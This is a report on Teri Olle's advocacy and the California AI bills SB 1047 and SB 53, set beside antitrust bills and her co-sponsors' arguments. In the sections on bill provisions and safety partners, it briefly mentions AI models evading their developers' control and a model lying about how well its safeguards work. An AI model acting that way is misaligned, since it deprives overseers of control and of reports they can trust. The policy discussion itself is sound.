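# Teri Olle on AI safety as a question of economic security and public power

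## Who Teri Olle is and how her organization came to sponsor AI bills

Teri Olle is a San Francisco lawyer and policy advocate who has led the California work of the Economic Security Project, a national nonprofit that campaigns for guaranteed income, tax credits and limits on the power of dominant companies. Economic security here means a household's ability to count on enough income and affordable necessities, not national security. In 2024 and 2025, the project's California advocacy arm, Economic Security California Action (ESCAA), co-sponsored two state bills on the most powerful artificial intelligence models: Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and Senate Bill 53, which he signed. Its partners on both bills were AI safety organizations, which worry mainly that advanced AI could cause mass casualties or escape human control.

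Olle briefly explained why her anti-poverty group joined that cause in Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024). She said a few technology executives and their investors should not get to decide what is safe and beneficial for everyone else.

### Career

Olle started as an attorney and soon moved into issue campaigns, according to the biography that accompanies her interview on Computer Says Maybe, a podcast about technology and the public interest. She worked on state and local efforts to ban toxic chemicals and pesticides, then on hunger and on getting more women into politics. She also helped found a political action committee for parents in local politics and was board president of Emerge California, which trains Democratic women to run for office. ProPublica's *Emerge California*, a nonprofit database entry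 last updated in 2012, lists a Teresa Olle among the group's directors.

None of these earlier jobs involved computing, and Olle's work on hunger shows most clearly what kind of advocate she was. Food Tank reported that she was Director of Policy and Advocacy at the SF-Marin Food Bank, in a region where one in four residents needed food assistance. *Moving Up the Ladder* (Olle, 2015), a slide deck for a food bank conference, described a policy department that had grown from one person to three the year before. Its job was to push for "policy reforms and program improvements that increase food security", and the slides set out a vision of modern, well-run food assistance programs that people with little money could rely on. The policy staff therefore worked on how government delivers a basic good, while the food bank also delivered food itself.

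Her title at the Economic Security Project has changed several times. She appears as Director of Economic Security California on an older staff list and as Vice President, Economic Security California on another. In August 2026 the organization's *Board of Directors* page, which also covers staff, listed her as Vice President of States Strategy. She spoke as director of ESCAA in public statements on both AI bills, and she was still testifying for it in April 2026. CalMatters' *Terry Oley*, a page of legislative testimony whose title misspells her name, records her at two hearings that month on a bill about companies that favor their own products, and at one in July 2025 on a change to the state's antitrust law.

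### The Economic Security organizations

The Economic Security Project is a national organization started by Natalie Foster, Dorian Warren and the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes. Economic Security California is its program in the state. Its affiliate ESCAA co-sponsors bills there and has a sister organization in Illinois. American nonprofits often keep a separate "Action" arm of this kind because tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do. Some official documents list the sponsor of SB 1047 as "Economic Security California", and others list ESCAA.

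Before it took up AI, the network worked mostly on getting cash to people. It backed guaranteed income pilots, which pay people regular sums to spend as they like, beginning with one in Stockton. It also pressed for the 2019 expansion of California's tax credits for low earners and families with young children. Beyond cash, it fought mergers and restrictive contracts and promoted public options, as the Economic Security Project's *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* describes.

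A public option is a service that government offers alongside private ones, and people can choose whether to use it. The project's example is CalRx, California's program to supply affordable medicines in a market that drug companies otherwise control. ESCAA applied the idea to compute, meaning the chips, data centers and cloud services that developers need to train and run AI models. Both bills included CalCompute, a proposed public cloud computing cluster, which ESCAA described as a public option from the 2024 campaign onward.

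### What a co-sponsor does

In the US Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it. California calls that person the author and uses "sponsor" for an outside organization that formally backs the bill. Sponsors commonly help the author draft the text, recruit allies and provide witnesses for hearings. They have no vote, and the author decides which amendments to accept. Legislative analyses list the two roles separately. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), for instance, names Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, as the author and lists ESCAA and its two partners under "source".

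Wiener wrote both AI bills. ESCAA's co-sponsors on SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit, and Encode Justice, a youth-led group that Sneha Revanur founded. Its co-sponsors on SB 53 were Encode Justice, by then usually called Encode or Encode AI, and the Secure AI Project, which works on policy for severe AI risks. Computer Says Maybe credits Olle with contributing to CalCompute, which it calls a lesser-known part of SB 1047.

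The table shows how the two bills moved through the legislature, based on the histories in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Concurrence is the Senate's final vote to accept changes made by the Assembly, the lower house.

| Step | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | February 7, 2024 | January 7, 2025 |
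| Senate vote | 32–1, May 21, 2024 | 37–0, May 28, 2025 |
| Assembly vote | 48–16, August 28, 2024 | 59–7, September 12, 2025 |
| Senate concurrence | 30–9, August 29, 2024 | 29–8, September 13, 2025 |
| Governor's decision | Veto, September 29, 2024 | Signature, September 29, 2025 |

This report gives the Assembly vote on SB 1047 as 48–16, the official count from the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists the members on each side by name. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, released by Senator Scott Wiener's office on the day of the vote, gave the result as 49–15.

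### SB 1047: safety duties, public compute and price rules

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and training one takes very large amounts of compute. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, during training. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener put the cost of such a model at more than $100 million and expected it to be substantially more powerful than anything that existed in February 2024. The bill placed no new duties on startups with smaller models.

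Under the March 2024 version of the bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzed, a developer had to determine before training a model whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". The term covered help with weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, damage on the same scale from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes for a human, and comparably severe threats. A developer that could not rule these out had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, write and follow a safety protocol, and test the model after training. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The state's attorney general could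 seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, not counting labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

The same bill required companies that sold access to a covered model, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish uniform price schedules. Neither could discriminate unlawfully or act anticompetitively in setting prices or choosing customers, though cluster operators could still offer free or discounted access to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers. Regulators have long put similar duties on railroads and telephone companies. A small AI firm that rents its compute from a large cloud company may also compete with that company's own models, and a public price list makes it easier to see whether the cloud company is treating the firm fairly. These pricing rules were the part of the two bills closest to the antimonopoly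 work ESCAA already did.

The legislature changed SB 1047 a good deal before sending it to the governor. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which reproduces the official digests of successive versions, shows that legislators dropped a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but kept a Board of Frontier Models. They replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with a plain statement of compliance to the attorney general, and moved the start of yearly independent audits from 2028 to 2026. The final bill kept the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

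Newsom vetoed the bill a month after the legislature's final vote. According to the Senate Rules Committee's summary, he agreed that the matter was urgent but wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology. He then convened a group of academic experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025.

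### SB 53: from two parts to a transparency law

AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) preserves the early text of Wiener's second attempt, which contained only a plan for CalCompute and protection for employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers. An employer could not punish a worker for telling the authorities about a "critical risk", which the text defined as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading control. Developers also had to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The bill did not require developers to test a model or publish anything about its safety.

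The bill that the Senate passed unanimously in May 2025 still lacked the safety disclosures. In early July, after the working group's report, Wiener announced amendments that added them, requiring developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. Encode AI (2025) presented the new provisions as a way to write the group's recommendations into law. Eight senators voted against the expanded bill when it returned to the Senate in September.

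By then the bill had also been scaled back again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions to opponents since the committee had last passed the bill in July. The bill no longer required independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million a year, and the whistleblower protections no longer covered contractors. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, still opposed the bill. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supported it, as did a coalition of labor, civil society and AI safety groups.

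The final law defines a frontier model by the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations. Any company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report when it releases one, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Its transparency reports must summarize the risk assessments for each new model. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

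The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

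SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and face penalties if they break it or mislead the public about it, but the state sets no standard for the framework. The law does not require a shutdown capability or bar the release of a dangerous model. It also omits the price rules, which were SB 1047's most direct link to antimonopoly policy. It keeps CalCompute as an order to produce a plan for the cluster, and in Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Olle gave CalCompute more space than the safety provisions.

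## Olle's case that AI is a question of corporate power

Olle argued for the two AI bills in press statements and short interviews between February 2024 and September 2025, usually in a paragraph or two. Across these statements, Olle argued that a few companies control the computing power and the large models, so they decide which AI research goes ahead and which products reach the market. These companies answer to investors, and the public has little say in either the benefits or the risks. In Olle's view, California should therefore set rules that hold AI developers to account, and it should own computing power that other people can use.

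### How owning computers becomes deciding what AI is for

Olle said in ABC 10's *State lawmaker proposes publicly owned ‘CalCompute’ for AI innovation* (2024), a Sacramento television report, that for-profit companies ran most of the computing power and the large models and made the decisions about them. "That corporate concentration really drives what we're seeing in the world," she said of innovation and research.

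The machines cost so much that their owners gain control over research. A hospital scientist with an idea that needs a very large model must raise the money to rent them or convince a company that the idea will be profitable. Some useful work may therefore never start, because no investor expects a return on it. In Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), the release that announced SB 1047, Olle said that people with ideas for the next breakthrough in science or medicine lacked the tools to pursue them. When the Senate passed the bill, Economic Security California Action (2024) quoted her on the researchers, academics and startups "who do not have hundreds of millions to invest".

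Investors matter for safety too. Months of testing before a release cost money and give rivals time to catch up, while the harm from a bad model may fall on people who never bought it. Olle put this more bluntly after the Assembly passed SB 1047 in August 2024, saying in a statement from Economic Security California Action that Big Tech had for decades "run roughshod over safety". When Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, she said in Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) that technology executives had until that day had "full control of AI". She said they had faced no guardrails against widespread harm and had not needed to think about benefits beyond their own profits or growth.

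The claim about guardrails is too strong. Two weeks earlier, the unsigned part of Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) had described the bill's safety provisions as writing into law "voluntary commitments already made by leading AI companies". So some guardrails existed, but the companies had chosen them and could drop them. Olle's August 2024 complaint that a few executives and investors would decide what is safe for everyone else survives this objection, and it does not depend on the executives being reckless. The same reasoning applies to the toxic chemicals she campaigned against earlier in her career, where the state sets limits even for careful manufacturers.

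Olle's argument also does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is. None of these statements describes a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control, though both bills do. People who doubt such scenarios can therefore still accept the argument. But it does not indicate how strict the rules should be. Olle praised both bills in much the same terms, although SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model and SB 53 cannot.

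Her remedy combines rules on testing and disclosure, which would deal with the risks, with CalCompute, which would let people pursue work that investors pass over. In the February 2024 release on SB 1047, she also claimed that public computing would itself protect people. She said AI that aims to serve the public cannot rely on the business practices corporations have used to gather power and profit, and "would function as a safeguard against such abuse". Wiener went further in the same release, saying that giving more people access to AI development would help align large systems with the values and needs of California communities.

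A public cluster might change what its own users build, but California would still need the rules to restrain a private company with a dangerous model. The rules would not replace CalCompute, because a company with an excellent safety framework can still ignore a disease that affects few paying customers. The notes for *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, Olle's 2024 interview on Computer Says Maybe, include the idea of a "public library for compute" and the question of whether more compute is really what people want right now. In press statements, Olle answers that question only indirectly, by listing uses such as medical research, climate change and disaster response.

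Olle is also somewhat imprecise about which companies she means. The unsigned text of the September 2025 releases names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as dominating AI computing. SB 53's safety duties fall on companies that train frontier models, and some of those, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of their computing from cloud companies. The companies with great power over prices can be different from the ones that train dangerous models. Olle's statements use "Big Tech" for both, which makes the case for the rules and the case for the cluster look more alike than they are.

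### Rules and innovation

Opponents of both bills said that oversight would drive away or stop innovation. Olle answered them more boldly over time. In August 2024, she said that SB 1047's guardrails "will not hamper progress". In September 2025, in her statement on the Assembly's passage of SB 53, she said that such guardrails "don't stifle innovation—they fuel it".

She gave her reasons in the same statement, her fullest on either bill. When a few giants control a market, she said, "innovation and public safety are at risk" and costs soar. She argued that fair rules let innovation flourish and give the public more confidence that a new technology is safe. She cited history in support of this but gave no examples.

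Dominance could harm safety because a company with few rivals loses fewer customers when it cuts corners and has more money to lobby against regulation. Olle seems to have had the lobbying in mind, since she accused "tech titans" of using fear to slow down any accountability.

The claim that rules fuel innovation conflates two kinds of rule. If the state makes a cloud company offer every customer the same terms, a startup that rents its servers gains directly. A duty to publish a plan for catastrophic risk can help the startup only indirectly, if the public comes to trust AI more and therefore uses it more. Olle offered no evidence that this happens. Her modest claim from 2024 is easier to defend, because both bills put their main duties on the largest developers and SB 53 required much that leading companies had already promised to do.

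### Price fixing, self-preferencing and monopoly

On April 8, 2025, Olle was in Sacramento to support two bills. Economic Security California Action (2025) promoted SB 53 together with Assembly Bill 325, a ban on algorithmic price fixing, as measures against corporate greed. Olle said companies should not "have a stranglehold on AI" or "rig prices with secret algorithms". Olle was therefore presenting SB 53 as part of an antimonopoly agenda before Wiener added the disclosures that make up most of its safety content.

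AB 325 deals with a gap in older law. Landlords who agree on rents by phone break antitrust law, but rents can rise the same way without a call if landlords all send their data to one software company and charge what it recommends. The best-known case is RealPage, whose software many corporate landlords used. Chao (2026), in *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, a policy brief for the Economic Security Project, put the effect at a 4 percent increase in rents, or about $70 a month on average. Economic Security Project's *California Governor Signs AB 325 to Stop Algorithmic Price Collusion* (2025) added the example of the four largest makers of potato products, which have more than 90 percent of the market and feed their data into one program called PotatoTrack.

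Newsom signed AB 325 on October 6, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it bars companies from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and from coercing another company into adopting a price an algorithm recommends. Olle summed up the principle in Economic Security California Action's *Governor Signs Landmark Legislation to Ban Algorithmic Price Fixing* (2025): "if it's illegal in a back room, it's illegal on a laptop."

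The next bill, Wiener's Senate Bill 1074, or the BASED Act, failed. It would have banned self-preferencing, which means using a platform to favor one's own products over competitors'. According to Economic Security California Action's *New Bill Would Ban Self-Preferencing by Trillion Dollar Big Tech Companies* (2026), the ban would have covered platforms with at least 100 million monthly users in the United States whose owners were worth $1 trillion or more. The release names Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple. ESCAA's co-sponsor this time was Y Combinator, a San Francisco company that funds and trains startups.

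Olle compared the platforms to a toll road that everyone has to use, whose owner then starts a trucking company. "They get the green lights while you get the red lights," she said in Courthouse News' *California senator seeks law to fight Big Tech’s market domination* (2026). Peter Krogh, a founder at the same press conference, had built a product that lets people run their phone's apps by voice, for example to book appointments or pay rent. He said his customers had to plug in a separate device because Apple's restrictions kept the product from working as an ordinary app.

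This is close to her complaint about AI. After testifying for the bill in April 2026, Olle said in Economic Security California Action's *Statement From Teri Olle on the Importance of Protecting Competition* (2026) that a company should not "own the infrastructure and use it to smother your competition". The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill 8–1, but the Senate's privacy committee split 3–3 on April 20, which stopped it, according to Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026). In Economic Security California Action's *Big Tech Influence Prevails Over Innovators, Advocates on Self-Preferencing* (2026), Olle said "David lost this round to Goliath" and promised to come back.

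The COMPETE Act, Assembly Bill 1776, proposed a more fundamental change to state law. California's main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act of 1907, covered companies that act together but, unlike federal law, had no general ban on monopolization by a single company. ESCAA co-sponsored the bill to close that gap, and a three-year study by the California Law Revision Commission supported the change.

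CalMatters (2026) reported that the California Chamber of Commerce made weakening the bill its top priority and ran a seven-figure advertising campaign against it. According to Wiley's *California Enacts COMPETE Act, Extending Reach of State Antitrust Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Senate removed the right of private companies and individuals to sue under the new provisions, leaving enforcement to the attorney general and district attorneys. Prosecutors also have to prove that a company has "substantial market power". The Senate then passed the bill 30–9 and the Assembly 55–15. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Dillard (2026) reported in *Newsom signs California antitrust law targeting dominant companies* that the Connected Commerce Council, which had warned that small businesses would lose sales, considered Amazon and Google potential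 targets.

Olle called the result a major victory. In Economic Security California Action's *California Senate Votes to End a Century of Monopoly Impunity* (2026), she described the lost right to sue as "one enforcement mechanism" and said the state would have its strongest tools against monopoly abuse in more than a century. The American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group that had helped write the bill, withdrew its support. The group said in *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* (2026) that private plaintiffs had historically brought about 90 percent of federal antitrust cases, and that the only known lawsuit under AB 325 so far came from consumers, who accused a network of gas stations of coordinating prices through software.

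The group is right that the new law will be much weaker if prosecutors lack money or interest. Its further claim, that Californians may end up with less protection than before, is harder to judge. Wiley's lawyers think private plaintiffs keep whatever rights they had under the older antitrust provisions, while the American Economic Liberties Project expects defendants to argue that some older claims now belong to prosecutors alone. The courts will have to settle that. Olle's celebration of the law fits a pattern in her press statements. She had also welcomed SB 53 after legislators cut its audits and most of its maximum penalty, and she did not weigh what was lost in the compromise in either statement.

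### Cash, medicine and computing

Antitrust law limits what dominant companies may do. The Economic Security Project's other main tools give people something directly, and CalCompute belongs with these. It most closely resembles CalRx, the state's public option for medicines. If a public option works, people who never use it may also gain, because private sellers have to compete with it.

The benefits reach households differently, however. A patient who buys a cheaper medicine saves money immediately. CalCompute would serve researchers, startups and public institutions, so a family with little money would gain only if one of them built something useful that the family could get. Public computing is therefore an indirect way to provide economic security as the project itself understands it.

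Guaranteed income is a looser parallel, but it rests on a similar idea about choice. A family with a regular payment can turn down a bad job or fix a car without asking anyone's permission. A scientist with access to a public cluster could likewise study a question that no investor had picked. But the family decides alone how to spend its money, while the scientist has to apply for time on the cluster and someone else decides who gets it. CalCompute would move part of that decision from company executives to a public body, and Olle's argument is largely about making that change.

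### The Economic Security Project's two papers on AI

The organization's fuller thinking on AI is in two papers by Becky Chao, whose words should not be attributed to Olle. *Building a New Political Economy for AI* (Chao, 2024) reports on an April 2024 workshop of 35 experts. It treats AI as a source of political and economic power and sorts possible responses into regulating, enforcing and building. Regulation includes privacy and labor law, possibly a dedicated AI regulator, and rules that separate companies operating at several points in the AI supply chain. Enforcement means using existing antitrust, consumer and civil rights laws. Building includes CalCompute and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers access to computing and data.

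Chao's 2024 paper is more cautious about government than Olle's statements. Chao asks how to use public power democratically "in the face of authoritarianism" and how to weigh a larger role for the state against its past abuses of marginalized communities, but leaves both questions open. A public cluster spreads power only if the government running it answers to the public, and Olle's statements assume that it does.

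The 2026 brief focuses more on household budgets. Chao proposes better unemployment insurance, noting that only 26 percent of unemployed people in 2022 had applied for it since losing their last job. She also suggests a cash income floor for workers displaced by AI, and warns that companies should not use such payments to justify replacing people. Other ideas include an "AI dividend" modeled on Alaska's payments from its oil fund, limits on AI surveillance at work, and higher electricity rates for data centers so that households do not pay for their growth.

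Chao separates two markets that Olle groups together as "Big Tech". She writes that the market for AI models and apps may look competitive to consumers, while a handful of gatekeepers control the cloud services and chips those products run on. The gatekeepers may also compete with their own customers. Chao suggests requiring them to offer equal terms to similar customers, which is close to what the price rules in SB 1047 would have done.

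The brief came out at about the same time as an OpenAI policy paper with some similar ideas, including a public wealth fund to give more people a stake in AI's growth. Asked about the paper for Politico's *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026), Olle said that "we have not so far seen OpenAI do the kinds of things" it was suggesting, or contribute to such policies. OpenAI had published the paper only the week before, so it had had little time to back new bills. But its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, did not name any legislation the company might support, and he had argued against a patchwork of state AI laws. Its president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to a political group that ran ads against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had passed a law similar to SB 53.

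Politico noted that OpenAI's foundation had given millions to nonprofits and $100 million for disease research, and that chief executive Sam Altman had paid for experiments with basic income. By Olle's reasoning, such giving does little to resolve concerns about corporate power, because the giver chooses the cause and the amount and can stop at any time. A tax or a public fund would put those choices in law. Olle told Politico that California's economic engine "could be more robust and better spread out".

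Neither of Chao's papers discusses catastrophic risk. The 2024 paper lists harms to workers, consumers, democracy and the climate, and it mentions CalCompute without naming SB 1047. The 2026 brief cites a survey in which 57 percent of respondents wanted more government oversight of AI even if it slowed progress. It mentions SB 53 only as the law that established CalCompute, leaving out the law's safety frameworks and incident reports. In statements on the two bills, Olle goes further, asking for both public computing and rules against widespread harm, but does not explain how an AI model might cause that harm.

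## How her AI safety partners argue for the same bills

Olle's co-sponsors were more specific about the harm they feared, arguing that a powerful model might escape its developer's control, shut down a power grid or help someone kill large numbers of people. They wanted the law to make developers look for such dangers before release, plan for them and tell the public or the state what they find.

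### From dangerous models to duties on developers

Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, made this case at the greatest length. In August 2024, he discussed SB 1047 for more than an hour on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. He took his list of dangers from President Biden's executive order on AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and AI systems that cause havoc on their own while evading human control.

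Calvin did not think the models of that time could do these things. Public estimates put the largest at about 10^25 operations in training, and he saw good evidence that models of that size were not very dangerous. SB 1047's threshold was ten times higher because the bill was meant for the next generation, which he expected in 2025. The companies building those models said they did not know what the models would be able to do, and Calvin thought that was reason enough to require tests.

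Calvin did not trust companies to do enough testing on their own, and called this a collective action problem. Even a company that wants to be careful loses ground if it spends months on tests while a rival releases its product. AI companies had promised the White House, and later promised again in Seoul, to test for serious risks. Calvin saw the bill as a way to attach legal consequences to those promises.

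The main legal tool in SB 1047 was a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard from ordinary negligence law. A court would ask whether a company had taken sensible precautions against a foreseeable danger, so the company would not have to pay for every harm involving its model. Calvin imagined that Meta tests a future model, finds that it can easily break into critical infrastructure, and adds a safeguard that makes it refuse. Meta then publishes the model for anyone to download and modify, and somebody cheaply strips out the safeguard and causes a catastrophe. Calvin thought Meta should not be able to disclaim all responsibility, though he accepted that people who value open release could object in good faith.

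Calvin said he liked liability partly because companies would owe nothing if the dangers turned out to be unreal. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, found that too dismissive, since testing costs money either way. Calvin put the cost at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training and compared it to insuring a house that will probably never burn down. But whether insurance is worth buying depends on the size of the risk, which he did not estimate, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is close to impossible has little reason to accept his argument. Unlike Olle's argument, though, his gives some guide to how strict the rules should be, because it ties what a developer should have to do to how dangerous its model is.

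SB 53 dropped the liability in SB 1047, which Wiener called "a liability law" on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He described SB 53 as largely a transparency law and expected public blowback to deter companies from admitting that they had no safety policy. The law also requires reports on some kinds of deception by AI models. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gives the example of a developer that installs controls to stop a model from helping with a bioweapon. If the model lies about how well those controls work, and the lie materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, the developer has to tell the state.

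Much of the evidence legislators had about these risks came from the companies. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quoted an OpenAI report from that April, which said the company's models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had published this voluntarily and could have withheld it. Newsom's working group had pointed to the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

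The committee's staff also thought disclosure would not be enough without outside checks, and compared a developer assessing itself to a student grading his own exam. Legislators nevertheless removed the independent audits from SB 53. Newsom has since signed a separate bill, SB 813, which creates a framework for third-party assessments of AI safety risks, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

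### The co-sponsors side by side

Press statements are easiest to compare when the speakers are reacting to the same event. The best example is *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener with statements from all three co-sponsors of SB 1047. His office had also published all three groups' statements when the Assembly passed the bill a month earlier, and Encode AI collected reactions to the SB 53 amendments in July 2025. For the signing of SB 53, the table uses Sneha Revanur's comment in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* and two statements Olle made that day, one for the Economic Security Project and the other in Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025).

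| Occasion | Speaker | Harm named | Who is responsible | Remedy | CalCompute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly passes SB 1047, August 2024 | Calvin, Center for AI Safety Action Fund | None specified | Nobody named | Safety testing and guardrails | No |
| | Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | Critical harm from more powerful models | Nobody named | "Workable solutions" | No |
| | Sunny Gandhi, Encode Justice | Unspecified AI harms | Nobody named | Proactive governance | No |
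| | Olle, ESCAA | Unchecked corporate power; "serious harm" | Big Tech | Accountability and a public say over technology | No |
| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Calvin | Catastrophic threats that may come quickly | Newsom | AI safety legislation | No |
| | Gandhi | Financial disruption, grid shutdown, biological weapons | Nobody named | Safeguards | No |
| | Olle | Industry power over policy; lack of guardrails | Tech industry and Newsom | Guardrails on development | No |
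| SB 53 amendments, July 2025 | Revanur, Encode | None specified | Developers | Transparency about safety and security | No |
| | Calvin, by then at Encode | None specified | Major tech companies | Turning voluntary promises into law | No |
| | Thomas Woodside, Secure AI Project | Insecure AI systems | Developers | Visibility into safety practices | No |
| | Olle | Computing power held by a few companies; unsafe AI | Wealthy tech companies; an inactive federal government | Safety disclosures and public computing | Yes |
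| SB 53 signed, September 2025 | Revanur | "Real risks and harms" | Nobody named | Oversight | No |
| | Olle | Benefits kept by a few companies; widespread harm | Big Tech executives | Safety standards and public computing | Yes |

Olle and her partners differed most in their reactions to the veto. Calvin called it a gamble with the public's safety. Gandhi listed possible disasters and said that young people would live with the consequences. Olle thought the veto showed the "enduring power and influence" of an industry that wanted light regulation and high profits. Calvin was therefore faulting Newsom for misjudging a risk, while Olle was faulting him for giving in to a lobby. Wiener's statement included some of both criticisms, since he complained about a lack of oversight of "massive corporations" and wanted the state to act before a catastrophe.

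None of the three co-sponsors, including Olle, mentioned CalCompute that day. In July 2025, only Olle did. The co-sponsors may have divided up the talking points, so leaving CalCompute out of a two-sentence quotation doesn't show much about a partner's priorities. Calvin's long interview is better evidence of his, and neither he nor Rodriguez mentioned CalCompute.

Olle's arguments also overlap a good deal with her partners'. She said SB 1047 could prevent serious harm, and in July 2025 she mentioned making AI safe before turning to public computing. Calvin said companies left to themselves would choose money and speed over safety, which is close to Olle's complaint about executives and investors. Encode and Olle also both opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws proposed in Congress. Encode had led five open letters against it, and Olle cited its defeat as a reason for California to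 act.

But the two sides explain corporate carelessness in nearly opposite ways. Olle said that public safety suffers when a few giants dominate a market, whereas Calvin argues that companies cut corners because rivals are close behind them. Both can be right if Olle means the cloud and Calvin means AI models, but their remedies still differ. Olle's antimonopoly bills and CalCompute are meant to bring in more competitors, and nothing in Calvin's argument suggests that more competitors would make anyone more careful. He would rely on a rule that binds all the leading developers, so that none of them loses by being careful.

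### Anthropic's support for SB 53

AI companies are potential allies under Calvin's approach, because a careful company gains from a rule that its rivals also have to follow. Anthropic (2025) gave nearly this reason when it endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025. It wrote that without the bill, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. The company would have preferred federal rules but thought AI would advance before the federal government acted. It favored SB 53's disclosure requirements over the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in SB 1047, and it did not mention CalCompute.

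Anthropic had been harder to win over in 2024. Calvin said it was neutral on SB 1047 at first and promised support if Wiener amended the bill. Among other things, it objected to the proposed state regulator because it doubted that California could find the money and the technical staff. Wiener dropped the regulator, which also saved the state money in a bad budget year. By the time of the veto, Anthropic considered the bill good on balance, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

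Calvin credited the company for this but added that it still had the incentives of a large company. He was also suspicious of executives who say they want regulation. He said they often mean that the state should make the rest of the industry do what they already do, and let them certify their own compliance.

That description fits SB 53 uncomfortably well. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize practices it already followed, and endorsed it three days after the September 5 amendments, by which time the bill no longer included independent audits. But Anthropic also wanted more than the bill contained. It wanted developers to describe their tests in greater detail and regulators to be able to update the rules, partly because a threshold based on training compute might miss some powerful models. Anthropic would have had little reason to ask for these changes if it only wanted to lock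 in its current practices.

The safety groups also have closer personal ties to the industry than ESCAA does. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety, and says he turned down $20 million of its shares. In her statements on the AI bills, Olle treats the large companies almost entirely as opponents, but on the day Newsom signed SB 53, her organization, the Economic Security Project, listed "backing from AI companies" among the bill's strengths.

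### How the two agendas came together

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist who sympathizes with the AI safety movement, wrote about the coalition on his blog Astral Codex Ten in October 2024. He called ESCAA a "generic progressive nonprofit" outside his own circle and said it had come up with the idea of CalCompute. "Apparently someone made some kind of deal," he wrote, and the group's "wish list" ended up in the same bill as the safety movement's.

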